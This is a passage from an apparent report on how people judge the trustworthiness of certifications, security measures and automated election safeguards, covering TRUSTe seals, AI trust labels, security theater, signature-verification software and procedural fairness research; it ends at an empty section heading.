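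Sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for certification, and Edelman (2006) pointed out that such a certifier earns nothing by rejecting an applicant. TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants reported about themselves. It concluded that none of the 3,416 user complaints since January 2003 required a member to change its practices. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and its terms forbade users to rely on its certifications.

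TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither fact refutes the findings, because the failure rate doesn't show which applicants fail. Suppose dubious sites are three times as likely to apply as honest ones, and the certifier rejects half of the dubious applicants but only a tenth of the honest ones. Even with that real scrutiny, a dubious site would still be about 1.7 times as likely as an honest one to end up with the seal.

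TRUSTe could have made a better objection, that its program covered privacy policies and placed no limits on spyware or the volume of email, which is much of what SiteAdvisor measured. But a seal could be accurate about privacy policies and still mislead the many users who, as Edelman argued, took it for a general sign of good practice. Edelman also served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. Sites with forms and downloads have more ways to fail an automated test, but TRUSTe's members still did worse when he compared only sites of that kind.

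The competing seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network, required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its apparent advantage rests on three bad sites out of 287 and is not statistically significant in any of Edelman's regressions. The checking was also slow, and the program had issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants.

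TRUSTe's seal lasted, although in theory users should learn to ignore a worthless seal and sites should then stop paying for it. One explanation is that its first members were good, and users who learned slowly kept giving new members the credit that the early ones had earned. None of the 28 sites TRUSTe certified in January 1998 later proved untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 it listed in January 2006. These figures assume that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped promised yearly rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

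### The padlock, and labels for AI

The padlock in a web browser's address bar was very good evidence that the browser had an encrypted connection to the site at that address, but almost no evidence that the site was honest. Many people took it as a sign of honesty. But a fraudster can encrypt a connection as easily as a bank can, and once certificates became free in the mid-2010s, either could get the padlock for almost nothing. When Google announced in 2023 that it would drop the icon from Chrome, it wrote that nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) used encryption, and that only 11% of participants in its research had understood precisely what the icon meant.

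Labels for AI systems could produce the same confusion. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested an existing Swiss mark, the Digital Trust Label. Companies earn it through an outside audit against 35 criteria, and auditors return twice during the three years it lasts, so its requirements are stricter than TRUSTe's were. In the study, 302 Swiss adults each chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same uses again, supposing that the AI had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

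Some of that rise may come from the study's design. Everyone saw the label between the two ratings, there was no control group that rated twice without it, and participants could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. The experiment shows that a label can raise trust, but because the systems were hypothetical and had no actual quality, it couldn't test whether a label raises trust more for better systems.

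The researchers also interviewed 12 people at length. The label's criteria cover security, data protection, fair treatment of users and reliability (such as keeping the service running), but not how often the AI is right. Some interviewees wanted a measure of this, and some warned that without one the label could produce "blind trust". Only 55% of those surveyed agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

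Results from other experiments differ on how much such marks affect trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, found that seals on AI systems generally did not change trust, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued them. Relying on the issuer is reasonable if people can judge it, because a seal is only as good as the checking behind it. If they can't, they have the same problem deciding whether to trust the certifier as they had with the software.

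A missing label is hard to interpret. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 participants fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a label graded like a traffic light. Trust rose with the grade, and participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a middle grade. If certification is voluntary, a missing label may only mean that nobody has applied for one. But if most good products had the label, a middle rating for an unlabeled one would be too generous. Labels on AI-generated content raise a similar problem.

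### Schneier's account of security theater

The security technologist Bruce Schneier popularized the term "security theater" in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003). He observes that security is both a reality and a feeling, and that either can exist without the other. Security theater makes people feel safer while doing little to make them safer. One of his examples is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports with unloaded guns in the months after the September 11 attacks.

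In his 2007 essay *In Praise of Security Theater*, Bruce Schneier argued that security theater can be justified. In a maternity ward, he noticed that each newborn wore an electronic ankle bracelet that would set off an alarm at the door. Strangers abduct only about one in 375,000 babies from hospitals, by his figures, and he thought the bracelets mostly served to calm parents. He made a similar point about the packaging that drug companies introduced after poisoned Tylenol capsules killed seven people in 1982. A poisoner with a syringe could get past the new seals, but people had become more afraid of medicine than the danger warranted, and the seals reduced that fear.

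His definition is useful but hard to apply, because you can't tell whether a measure makes people much safer just by looking at it, and effectiveness is difficult to test. Paper records from voting machines are a hard case. In some places, voters make their choices on a screen and the machine prints a ballot for them to check before casting it. *Not enough voters detecting ballot errors and potential hacks, study finds* (University of Michigan, 2020) reported that voters missed over 93% of the errors on such printouts. For an individual voter, the check is close to theater. But if a hacked machine changed one choice on each of 1,000 ballots, up to about 70 voters might notice, and that many complaints could expose the attack if officials took them seriously.

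A claim about a tool can also be security theater. SAVE is useful as a first screen, but an official who presents its flags as a count of noncitizen voters misleads the public.

Schneier's defense of theater is harder to judge. In the maternity ward, parents are more afraid than they should be, and the bracelet reduces their fear until their trust is at about the right level. But they would stay just as calm if abductions became common and the bracelets stopped nobody. In this report's terms, their trust matches without tracking, and it would stay well placed only while someone else monitored the real danger and was willing to warn them.

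The hospital could simply tell parents the number, but the best argument for theater is that facts often fail to reassure people. The messages sent to conservative Texans in 2024 did not raise their general confidence in elections, and an office that sees accurate information fail may reasonably want something that appeals to feelings.

Security theater can also harm other people, which the maternity ward example doesn't show. In the earlier signal example, 60% of good offices and 10% of bad ones send the signal. If offices learn that a look-alike version calms the public, and the share of bad offices sending it rises to 40%, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.5. A resident who sees the signal should then be 60% confident in the software, down from 86%. The honest offices lose most of the benefit of the signal they earned. People who discover that one measure was for show also have a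 reason to doubt the next one, even if it is real.

The US Supreme Court accepted something close to Schneier's defense in a 2008 case about Indiana's photo ID law. According to *The Effect of Voter ID Laws on Beliefs in Electoral Integrity* (Landry, 2020), the Court acknowledged that there was no evidence of voter fraud in the state, but upheld the law partly because the state had an interest in protecting public confidence. An ID law, unlike a baby's bracelet, burdens people who may get no reassurance from it, because some eligible voters lack the required documents.

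Schneier now puts more weight on explaining real protections. *How Cybersecurity Fears Affect Confidence in Voting Systems* (2025), which he wrote with Ryan Shandler and Anthony DeMattee, describes a survey of more than 3,000 voters before and after the 2024 election. They randomly assigned participants to see either fictional news reports of cyberattacks or neutral reports. Reports of attacks lowered trust in the election even when the target was unrelated, such as the power grid. To restore trust, the three recommend showing people how officials protect elections and how they catch and correct failures, rather than offering irrelevant reassurance.

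### When being seen is part of the protection

Some measures work because people see them. A dummy security camera records nothing, but it may stop a burglary if the burglar thinks it is real. This makes security theater harder to define, since a measure that catches nobody may have prevented a lot of harm. Announcing a safeguard can also be part of how it works, as well as evidence about it.

Deterrence works only on people who weigh the risk. Voting twice would gain someone one extra vote out of perhaps millions and risk prison, so even a small chance of detection should deter most people. But suppose a scam account costs $2 to set up and earns $50 if the filter misses it. If the filter catches 90% of accounts, each new one still brings in $5 on average, more than its setup cost, so announcing the filter won't deter a scammer who does the calculation. A warning also cannot deter people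 who don't know they are breaking a rule, such as the Texans who registered after misunderstanding a question at the driver's license office.

Visible checks can also deter people who have done nothing wrong, such as the citizen in Cameron County who hesitated to take his papers to a county building. If a citizenship check keeps some noncitizens from registering and some naturalized citizens from voting, a measure of its effectiveness should count both effects.

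Announcing a measure may also just move the harm elsewhere. A thief who sees a lock on one steering wheel can walk to the next car. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998) studied Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in cars so that police could trace them. Thieves knew it existed but not which cars had it. Car theft fell in cities where more owners installed it, and most of the benefit went to owners without it. An election office can similarly announce that it checks signatures without publishing the score at which the software flags one.

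To show that an announcement deters violations, you have to vary the announcement and, as with any estimate of harm prevented, count violations independently of the safeguard. The economist Benjamin Olken (2007) tested deterrence this way in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads. Before construction, he told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would certainly examine the project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers measured theft independently of the auditors by digging samples from the finished roads and estimating what the roads should have cost. The share of spending unaccounted for was about eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

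An election office could adapt the design by mailing a notice about its checks for double voting to a random half of voters, then comparing everyone's voting records across states. It would need very many voters because cases would be so rare, and it would also have to compare turnout between the two groups to see whether the notice had frightened off eligible people.

### What experiments on theater in elections found

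Photo ID laws are the most studied example of whether a visible election safeguard reassures people, and the results conflict. Ansolabehere and Persily (2008) found that voters under stricter ID rules thought fraud was just as widespread as other voters did. But states with and without such laws differ in many ways, and a comparison at one moment can't separate the laws' effect from those differences. Landry used four national surveys between 2008 and 2016 to compare changes in opinion in eight states that adopted ID laws with changes elsewhere. Adoption lowered belief in voter impersonation by about a fifth of a standard deviation, about the difference in that belief between people with a high school diploma and people with a four-year degree.

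Cantoni and Pons used the same method and survey, and concluded that strict ID laws had no effect on fraud, actual or perceived. Landry attributes the disagreement mainly to which laws each analysis counted. His estimate covers any law that requires ID, while theirs covers only laws that require a voter without ID to take further steps before the ballot counts, so the two analyses rest on almost entirely different states and years. His estimate is also fragile because only eight states changed their laws.

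Another possible reason for weak effects is that people don't know the rules. In a 2015 survey, only 57% of people in states with strict photo ID laws knew that their state had one. In 2017 two political scientists and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, tested whether telling people would help. They drew 28,000 people with landlines from Virginia's voter file, randomly chose some as a control group, and mailed the rest one of three postcards about the state's photo ID requirement. After the election, the researchers used automated calls to ask people how many fraudulent votes they thought there had been.

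On a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (many), those who got a card averaged 2.01 and the others 2.18, a difference that chance could easily produce. After adjustment for party, age and other characteristics, the card made people an estimated 9.5 percentage points more likely to answer "none", which was statistically significant. The unadjusted gap was only two points, 44% against 42%. The analysis also rests on 431 people, about 1.5% of those called, and only about 100 of them were in the control group. These results are only weak evidence that the cards worked.

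Requiring photo ID makes it harder to impersonate another voter at a polling place, so learning of the requirement is a reason to expect less fraud. It is a small reason, because impersonation was already very rare. People who gave lower estimates of fraud were probably closer to the truth, but the requirement explains little of why.

The most direct test of security theater was Rice University's *People can tell if they are voting on a secure system*, in which 90 people voted in a mock election using one of three paper ballots. One ballot was standard, and another used Prêt à Voter, a system that protects secrecy and lets voters verify their ballots. The third had sham features that looked protective but did nothing. Half of those who used the real system felt more confident, compared with 16.7% of those who used the plain or sham ballots. Participants rated the real system the most secure,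 and the sham features did not fool them.

If the groups were equal in size, this compares 15 people out of 30 with 10 out of 60. The gap of 33 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance, though the true gap could be anywhere from about 13 to 54. The sham result is less certain, because a study with 30 people in a group will usually miss any effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. The study showed that the sham did not work nearly as well as the real thing, but not that it had no effect, and a different sham might have been more convincing.

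Voters may have recognized the real system because they could follow how it worked. The Prêt à Voter ballot comes in two parts, and separating them keeps the vote secret. Llewellyn, Schneider and colleagues found in *Testing Voters’ Understanding of a Security Mechanism Used in Verifiable Voting* that about two-thirds of participants confidently understood this. But in *From Error to Error*, a separate study by the same Rice group, Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues found that voters using Prêt à Voter and two other highly secure systems failed to cast a vote at all 42% of the time. The extra confidence in the Rice mock election was warranted as far as tampering goes, but a voter who also assumed her vote would count might have been wrong.

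The third experiment is from Espinoza (2025), *Inspiring Confidence and Easing Insecurity in the Pre-election period*. About two months before the 2024 election, 1,287 US adults read a made-up news article on recruiting election workers in Maricopa County, Arizona. Half read that the county was recruiting military veterans and their families, and the other half read the same article without the veterans. On a scale from −3 to 3, confidence in the county's elections was 0.20 higher (0.16 standard deviations) among those who read about veterans. They were also about eight percentage points more likely to be very confident that voters would be safe. Espinoza notes that there is no known evidence that employing veterans makes elections more secure, so this extra trust is unwarranted.

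Confidence in elections in the participants' own area, which was higher to begin with, did not change detectably. The effect in Maricopa County was largest, roughly 0.36 standard deviations, among people who believed that Joe Biden's 2020 victory was illegitimate. They remained about half a standard deviation less confident than people who had accepted the result and read the plain article. Schneier's defense is strongest for this group, because reviews of the 2020 election had found its results accurate and an irrelevant cue moved these people's beliefs closer to the facts. But the same article would have raised their confidence just as much if the county had been badly run.

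Study size may explain much of why sham ballots failed and veterans succeeded. A study needs a little over 600 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Espinoza had that many, but the Rice researchers had about 30, so they would probably have missed the effect even if their sham ballots had been as persuasive as the veterans.

There are also reasons to think the difference is real. The Rice participants handled the ballots themselves and could see whether a feature did anything, while readers of the Maricopa article had nothing to inspect, and most lived nowhere near the county. The sham features also implied a mechanism, which a person can find implausible, whereas the veterans' effect came from warm feelings about a group, which don't depend on any mechanism. Announcements about automated safeguards are usually closer to the Maricopa article than to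 the Rice ballots. Voters learn of signature software from a news story or a video, and they can't take it apart. If these reasons explain the difference better than sample size does, sham claims about software should fool people more easily than sham ballots did.

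## Whether people trust a check more when a machine does it

When an election office announces that it is using signature-checking software, it rarely explains how the software works. Voters still learn that a machine is now involved, and that alone may affect how much they trust the check. Whether their trust rises or falls depends on what they believe about machines in general and what they can learn about this one.

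Voters now meet machines at nearly every stage of an election. According to Georgia Tech, electronic systems count more than 95% of US ballots, whereas two decades ago most people voted with mechanical levers or punch cards. By 2022, poll workers in 83% of US jurisdictions used electronic poll books to look up eligible voters. Much of this equipment is not AI, since a poll book only finds a name on a list. Signature verification is the clearest use of AI in election offices, because the software has to estimate whether two signatures came from the same person. Some offices also use software to match voter records across lists, or chatbots to answer voters' questions. *In cyber we trust?* (Murray and Albert, 2025) cites a database of 47 countries that use fingerprints to register or identify voters. Biometric identification failed in Ghana's 2012 elections, mainly because the system lacked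 real-time connections and officials lacked training.

### How people judge what they cannot inspect

Liao and Sundar proposed a model, MATCH, of how people come to trust an AI system. The name stands for the AI model, its affordances, its trustworthiness cues and the heuristics people apply to them. Users can't directly see the AI model's real qualities, such as its ability, the intentions behind it and the soundness of its process. They see cues, which come from what the system produces, what its makers disclose and how it feels to use (the "affordances"). They process each cue either carefully, by weighing the information itself, or quickly, by applying a heuristic, or rule of thumb, such as "experts approved it, so it must be good".

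Liao and Sundar illustrate this with an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses. A doctor can check a suggestion against her own knowledge, but a patient can't, so he may trust the app because he thinks machines are accurate or because it agrees with his own guess. If the app also explains its reasoning, the doctor can look for mistakes in the explanation, but the patient may be impressed just because the app gives one.

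Most voters are in the patient's position. Few could evaluate signature software, and someone with one vote has little reason to read a test report. A quick rule, such as trusting software that an independent auditor has approved, can still serve them well if the auditor tested it properly. Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if its maker uses it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the system, and it leads its intended users to trust the system appropriately. An honest cue can fail the last condition, for example when voters wrongly take a 99.99% accuracy figure to mean that nearly all of a tool's flags are right.

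MATCH deliberately sets aside trust in the institution behind a system, which matters a great deal in elections. The Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, includes it. The model separates a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness people perceive, and names four things that have to go right for the two to match:

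| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail with signature software |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue reflects how good the system is | The office shows a polished video, which it could make for bad software too |
| Availability | People can get hold of the cue | The office has never measured or published its error rates |
| Detection | People notice it | The error rates are on page 40 of a report |
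| Utilization | People interpret it correctly and give it the right weight | A reader takes high overall accuracy to mean that the flags are reliable |

A failure at any step keeps error rates from properly informing a voter's judgment. If half of all offices publish their error rates, half of their voters see the figures, and half of those voters understand them, then only one voter in eight has a properly informed judgment.

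Utilization is the hardest step to fix by publishing more information. Research that Schlicker and colleagues cite suggests that lay people give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale tests. How far this misleads a voter depends on the experience. Suppose she doesn't know whether her county's software wrongly flags 1% of genuine signatures or 5%, and thinks the two equally likely. If her ballot goes through without trouble, the chance that she has the better software rises only from 50% to 51%, and even years of smooth voting add little evidence. If the software flags her genuine signature, the chance that she has the worse software rises to 83%. A news story about one stranger's rejection is much weaker evidence than her own rejection, because even the better software would flag about 1,000 of 100,000 genuine ballots, so a reporter could find such a voter whichever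 software the county used.

In this model, whether a system is trustworthy also depends on each person's standards and circumstances. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin. A light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient who both require 90% accuracy should reach opposite conclusions about it. A citizenship check that makes far more errors on naturalized citizens than on other voters raises the same problem, and signature software may do so for a voter whose handwriting changed after a stroke.

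Most people also rely on other people's judgments of a system. A developer might tell a certifier the accuracy of its software but not the precision. The certifier issues a label, the election office mentions the label, and the voter hears only that the software is certified. Everyone in this chain could be honest, and the voter still wouldn't learn the precision, which is the figure she most needs. Some people in such chains are dishonest, as when Volkswagen supplied fraudulent emissions data.

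Both models come from earlier research on how people judge websites, automation and each other, and neither paper tested its model in a new experiment. The models are more useful for finding where a judgment goes wrong than for predicting whether voters will prefer a machine or a person.

### Two opposite beliefs about machines

The machine heuristic is the belief that machines are more neutral, exact and reliable than people. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim (2019) found that people who held it strongly were more willing to give their credit card details to an automated travel agent than to a human one. The belief is appealing in elections because software has no party and doesn't get tired. But software can still treat some voters worse than others, and the people who choose its settings belong to parties.

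Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to prefer a person's judgment even when an algorithm's is at least as good. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) gave it the name after running forecasting experiments. People who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less likely to bet on it than on a human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Researchers now also use the term for a general reluctance to let machines decide, often because people feel that machines are cold and can't take a person's circumstances into account.

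Whether people trust a machine more seems to depend mostly on the kind of task. Min Kyung Lee (2018) found that people thought decisions by an algorithm and a human manager equally fair when assigning and scheduling work, but thought the algorithm less fair when hiring and evaluating people. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that lay people followed advice on numerical estimates more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm. So people tend to favor machines for work that looks like measuring or calculating, and humans for work that looks like judging a person.

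Schlicker and colleagues describe research in which people overestimate a system at first, underestimate it after seeing it fail, and react more strongly to early errors. Trust can therefore swing from too high to too low even though the software hasn't changed. Election software is prone to this because its ordinary errors are hard to see. Nobody notices a forged ballot that gets through, and usually only the voter concerned learns that a valid ballot was rejected. The public may go for years without hearing of a mistake and then hear of several in one week.

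These patterns suggest that voters should be comfortable with machines counting ballots, a mechanical task, and polling by States United shows that most are. Georgia Tech nevertheless argues that unease with digital systems is an overlooked cause of distrust in elections. Both can be true because some people think a scanner counts well but worry that somebody could tamper with it. In a 2018 Pew survey, 55% of US adults had little or no confidence that election systems were secure from hacking. Neither the machine heuristic nor algorithm aversion covers this worry about outsiders attacking the machine.

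### Electronic poll books and fingerprints

Murray and Albert tested whether election technology makes elections seem more legitimate. Their two experiments were part of a survey of 800 US adults, half of them registered voters, in June and July 2022. In one, people read an illustrated description of voters checking in with either a paper or an electronic poll book. In the other, the voters either had to show conventional identification, such as a driver's license, or could choose face or fingerprint recognition instead. Participants then answered six questions about the election's legitimacy and ten about whether its procedures were fair, and Murray and Albert averaged the answers into scores from 0 to 10.

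They expected both technologies to raise legitimacy by making the process seem fairer. Neither did:

| Technology | People analyzed | Change in legitimacy | Change with fairness held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic poll book instead of paper | 466 (464 with fairness) | −0.31 (p = .11) | −0.24 (p = .052) |
| Biometric option added | 366 (362 with fairness) | −0.05 (p = .83) | −0.09 (p = .55) |

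Murray and Albert's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that electronic poll books reduce perceived legitimacy. They emphasize the 0.24-point drop, which they estimated by holding fairness constant. But people rated fairness after reading the description, so that estimate leaves out any effect the poll book had by changing how fair the process seemed. The simple comparison is a better guide to the whole effect, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.7 points to a rise of less than 0.1. Electronic poll books may have lowered legitimacy a little or not at all, but they probably didn't raise it by much. The estimated drop, about 0.16 standard deviations, is the same size as the boost that military veterans gave to confidence in Maricopa County.

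A larger problem is that Murray and Albert dropped everyone who failed each experiment's manipulation check, a question that tests whether people took in what they had read. In the poll book experiment, 41% of the sample failed. They report that 46% failed in the biometric experiment, but they kept only 369 of the 800 people, which implies that 54% failed.

Failure rates also differed between groups. The poll book analysis kept 304 people who had read about the electronic version and 169 who had read about paper. If about 400 people started in each group, 76% of the first passed and 42% of the second. In the biometric experiment, 67% of those offered the new option passed, compared with 25% of the others. One likely reason is that people remember a fingerprint scanner more easily than they remember its absence. The remaining groups were no longer a random split of the original sample. The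 people who passed after reading about paper may have been unusually attentive, or may have trusted elections more to begin with. Murray and Albert found the groups similar in age, sex, race, education and party, though not in the share of registered voters. Those comparisons can't detect a difference in attention or prior trust. The pictures also differed in more than the poll book, because security rules kept the researchers from photographing real poll books.

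The study's strongest result is that, in both experiments, people who rated the procedures one point fairer rated the election about 0.8 points more legitimate. The experiments didn't randomly vary fairness, so this doesn't show that an office can raise legitimacy by making its procedures seem fairer. The same people rated fairness and legitimacy minutes apart, and someone who thinks officials steal elections will give low marks to both. The technologies barely changed the fairness ratings, so the experiments can't show how a larger change would affect legitimacy.

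Murray and Albert suggest that news of Russian interference in the 2016 election made people wary of electronic systems. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Electronic poll books can shorten check-in and keep voter lists more accurate, but if they are slow to synchronize, somebody could vote twice before the devices update. People who read the descriptions had no figures on how often these benefits or failures occur. Any change in their trust came from what they already believed about technology, so neither a rise nor a fall would have been warranted.

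A field experiment in Afghanistan, which Murray and Albert cite, had a more encouraging result. Eli Berman and colleagues (2019) tested whether photographing the vote totals posted at randomly chosen polling centers would discourage officials from altering them. The measure reduced fraud, and people nearby became more favorable toward the government. Unlike the American participants, they lived where the technology had made an actual election cleaner, which is probably a better basis for warranted trust than a description of a device.

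### Signature software and who gets the blame

*Signed, Sealed, Counted?* (*Political Research Quarterly*, 2025) reports the experiments most relevant to AI in election offices. The experiments measured how comfortable people were with algorithms that verify signatures on mail ballots and tested what might change that comfort. Respondents trusted automated and non-automated checks about equally.

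An average difference of zero can arise in at least two ways. People may not care who compares the signatures, or trust in machines' measurements and distrust of their judgment may cancel out. Signature checking could easily prompt both, since comparing shapes looks like measurement, while deciding whether an elderly voter's shaky signature is still hers looks like judgment. If 30% of people trusted the software more than a person and 30% trusted it less by the same amount, the average difference would be zero even though most people had a preference. An office that adopted the software would then reassure some voters and worry others.

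Machine and human checks warrant equal trust only if they work equally well. VentureBeat's *Automatic signature verification software threatens to disenfranchise U.S. voters* describes a 2020 Stanford study of California, which found that the software raised the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, or 74%, in counties without human review. This implies a rise from about 2.3% to 4%. Forged ballots are so rare that most of the additional ballots rejected were probably genuine. Human review of the software's decisions may therefore matter more to voters than whether software is used at all.

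Respondents in *Signed, Sealed, Counted?* also had no clear idea of the threshold for rejecting a ballot. Signature software typically gives each comparison a score, and policymakers choose the score below which a signature fails. A higher cutoff catches more forgeries but also flags more genuine signatures. Suppose 100,000 genuine ballots and 100 forged ones arrive. A cutoff of 50 might catch 60 forgeries and flag 1,000 genuine signatures, while a cutoff of 80 might catch 90 forgeries and flag 8,000 genuine signatures. A voter who hears that her county "requires 80% confidence" may think this is just the safer setting. In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model's terms, the threshold is relevant and she has noticed it, but she can't use it unless the election office also publishes both error rates.

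When the check made a mistake, respondents blamed election officials more than the algorithm, though this depended on the kind of error and the respondent's party. Blaming officials is reasonable, since they bought the software, set the cutoff and decided whether anyone would review the results. It also gives them a reason to get these choices right. But it could make trust in the software depend less on how well it works. A voter who blames careless staff for every wrong rejection may go on trusting a bad program, and may trust it just as much when a better-run county adopts it.

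### Protections people assume, and what spending suggests

Many people trust a system because they assume somebody has already checked it. Pfeuffer cites research in which people often presumed, without good evidence, that AI products in areas such as healthcare and hiring had safeguards like those the European Commission recommends. Unlike security theater, this kind of trust doesn't depend on a show of safety, so a company that says nothing about testing can benefit as much as one that tests carefully.

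*E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), a study of online voting, reports high trust in machines that print a voter's choices on a paper ballot. Most voters miss errors on these printouts, so their trust doesn't seem to depend on whether they check them.

Clearer evidence comes from a real election in the Australian state of Victoria, where some voters used vVote, which grew out of the verifiable Prêt à Voter system. *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (2015) describes a survey of voters who used it in London. Most trusted the system implicitly. Many didn't understand what the verification steps were for, and some thought the receipt showed how they had voted, which it was designed not to do. The researchers had hoped to find that some people verified their ballots because they were worried, but they could not detect such a link. Most voters still took part in the steps, and many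 said they would check their receipts at home. Those who did would have helped protect the election even without understanding why, but stated intentions are weak evidence that they followed through.

How much a safeguard costs may also affect whether people trust it. In 2022 Denver's city council approved $398,000 for a new ballot-sorting machine. An adviser in the clerk's office said the current machines had no active problems, and that the aim was for voters to feel confident. Shoppers often take a high price as a sign of quality, especially when they know little about the product. In *The Cost of Electoral Confidence*, Loffredo, Flores and Stewart (2023) tested whether voters judge elections the same way. They surveyed 2,000 Americans and analyzed responses from the 1,813 who passed all the attention checks.

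The evidence that higher election spending raises confidence was mixed. People who read about a proposal to raise spending by 40% were no more likely to expect better-run elections than people who read about a 5% rise. When respondents compared two similar states that spent different amounts per voter, they expected the higher-spending state to run more convenient elections, but not more accurate or secure ones. When asked directly, 59% disagreed that more funding would make them more confident. Among Democrats, 59% agreed, while 74% of Republicans disagreed.

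In a further experiment, Loffredo and colleagues told every participant what a presidential election costs, either as $5 billion in total or as $30 per voter, and the wording made no difference to confidence. Because everyone was given a figure, the experiment couldn't show whether learning the cost affects confidence. Spending is a poor guide to security anyway, since an office can pay a lot for equipment that doesn't improve it.

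Respondents also ranked six areas of election administration by how much they deserved extra time and money. Voter registration was the most common first choice, at 32%. Post-election audits and recounts, which can reveal whether the machines counted correctly, were the most common last choice, at 34%.

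## How fair procedures earn trust, and when they mislead

A voter who can't evaluate signature software can still see whether the election office explains why her ballot was flagged and asks for her side, or rejects the ballot and tells her nothing. Research on courts and the police has found that how people are treated affects whether they accept a decision, even one that goes against them. In experiments on social media, though, people's views depended more on whether they agreed with the decision.

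### Why people accept decisions that go against them

*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, traces the research to the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker in the 1970s. They asked American students to imagine disputes and several ways of settling them. A strong majority thought it fairest for an advocate to present each side's case to a neutral third party, who then decided. Under this system, the disputants give up the decision but keep control of what the decision maker hears. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted that control because it improved their chances of a fair result.

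Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale, and his colleague Allan Lind argued that fair treatment also matters because it shows people how an authority regards them and the groups they belong to (Tyler and Meares, 2014). A litigant whose judge listens to her can feel that she counts even if she loses the case.

Court Review's *Special Issue on Procedural Fairness* sets out four things Tyler says people expect. Voice is the chance to give their side. Neutrality means that an unbiased decision maker applies the rules consistently and shows how they reached the decision. Respect means treating people with dignity and visibly protecting their rights. Trustworthy motives are a sincere wish to help, which authorities show by listening and explaining their decisions. Someone who loses after experiencing all four has little reason to think bias or contempt caused the result.

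In the 1980s New Jersey learned by accident how much people value having a voice. To reduce the load on its courts, the state sent car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to a short arbitration hearing, whose result the parties could reject. The courts got busier instead, because litigants who would once have settled privately now wanted their hearing. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. Both plaintiffs and defendants said that telling their side mattered more to them than winning or saving money.

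Other field studies compared procedure with outcome. In federal courts in nine states, litigants could accept an arbitrator's award or go on to trial. How fair they thought the hearing was predicted their choice more strongly (standardized coefficient 0.47) than the size of the award did (0.20). A standardized coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which one measure changes when another rises by one standard deviation. In a California survey by Tyler and Yuen Huo, people's acceptance of decisions by police and courts was most strongly related to trust in the officials' motives (0.46), followed by fair treatment (0.32) and the fairness of the outcome (0.09). But for whether people actually complied, none of the three coefficients exceeded 0.12.

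These are correlations, and the political scientist James Gibson argued that Tyler had the causation backwards. He thought people who already regard an institution as legitimate then judge its procedures fair. In 1987 survey data he found a correlation of 0.42 between fairness and legitimacy, 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, and only 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and a colleague replied that this is the expected result if fairness affects acceptance through legitimacy, because 0.42 × 0.15 is about 0.06. The figures therefore fit both theories. MacCoun thinks the causation almost certainly runs both ways, and the same may be true of fairness and legitimacy in the poll book and biometric experiments.

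### What software can supply

A program can apply a bad rule to everyone as consistently as a good one, so neutrality is harder to achieve than it looks. When Facebook required people to use their real names, its software repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill, as Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recount in *Contestability For Content Moderation*.

A program can also give people a kind of voice. It can prompt a voter to explain why her signature looks different, and a current language model can process her answer and generate a reply. She has a real say if her answer can change the result, as when she writes that she has had a stroke and the office then compares her ballot with a more recent signature. If the form only stores her answer, she just appears to have a say.

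Courteous, specific messages can convey some respect. Trustworthy motives are harder to convey because software has no motives, so people have to judge those of whoever chose and runs it.

Katsaros, Kim and Tyler reviewed recent studies to see whether reliance on algorithms rules out procedural justice. They concluded that it doesn't, and that platforms can automate enforcement and still give users a chance to be heard, explain decisions and treat people with respect. They add that platforms would need to understand what people like and dislike about algorithms. Because they concluded only that fair automated enforcement is possible, a platform can't cite them as endorsing the automated notices it already sends.

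People do seem to want a person involved. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, described government decisions on policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees, and varied who made them:

- an official alone;
- an official who always did her own analysis alongside a computer's prediction;
- an official who usually just followed the computer;
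- a computer that nobody could override.

Participants judged the procedures without learning any results. They rated the official who did her own analysis with a computer's help as fairest and the computer alone as least fair. They saw little difference between an official working alone and one who mostly followed the computer. Their fairness ratings partly reflected guesses about how accurate each procedure was.

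### Who decides, and whether people agree

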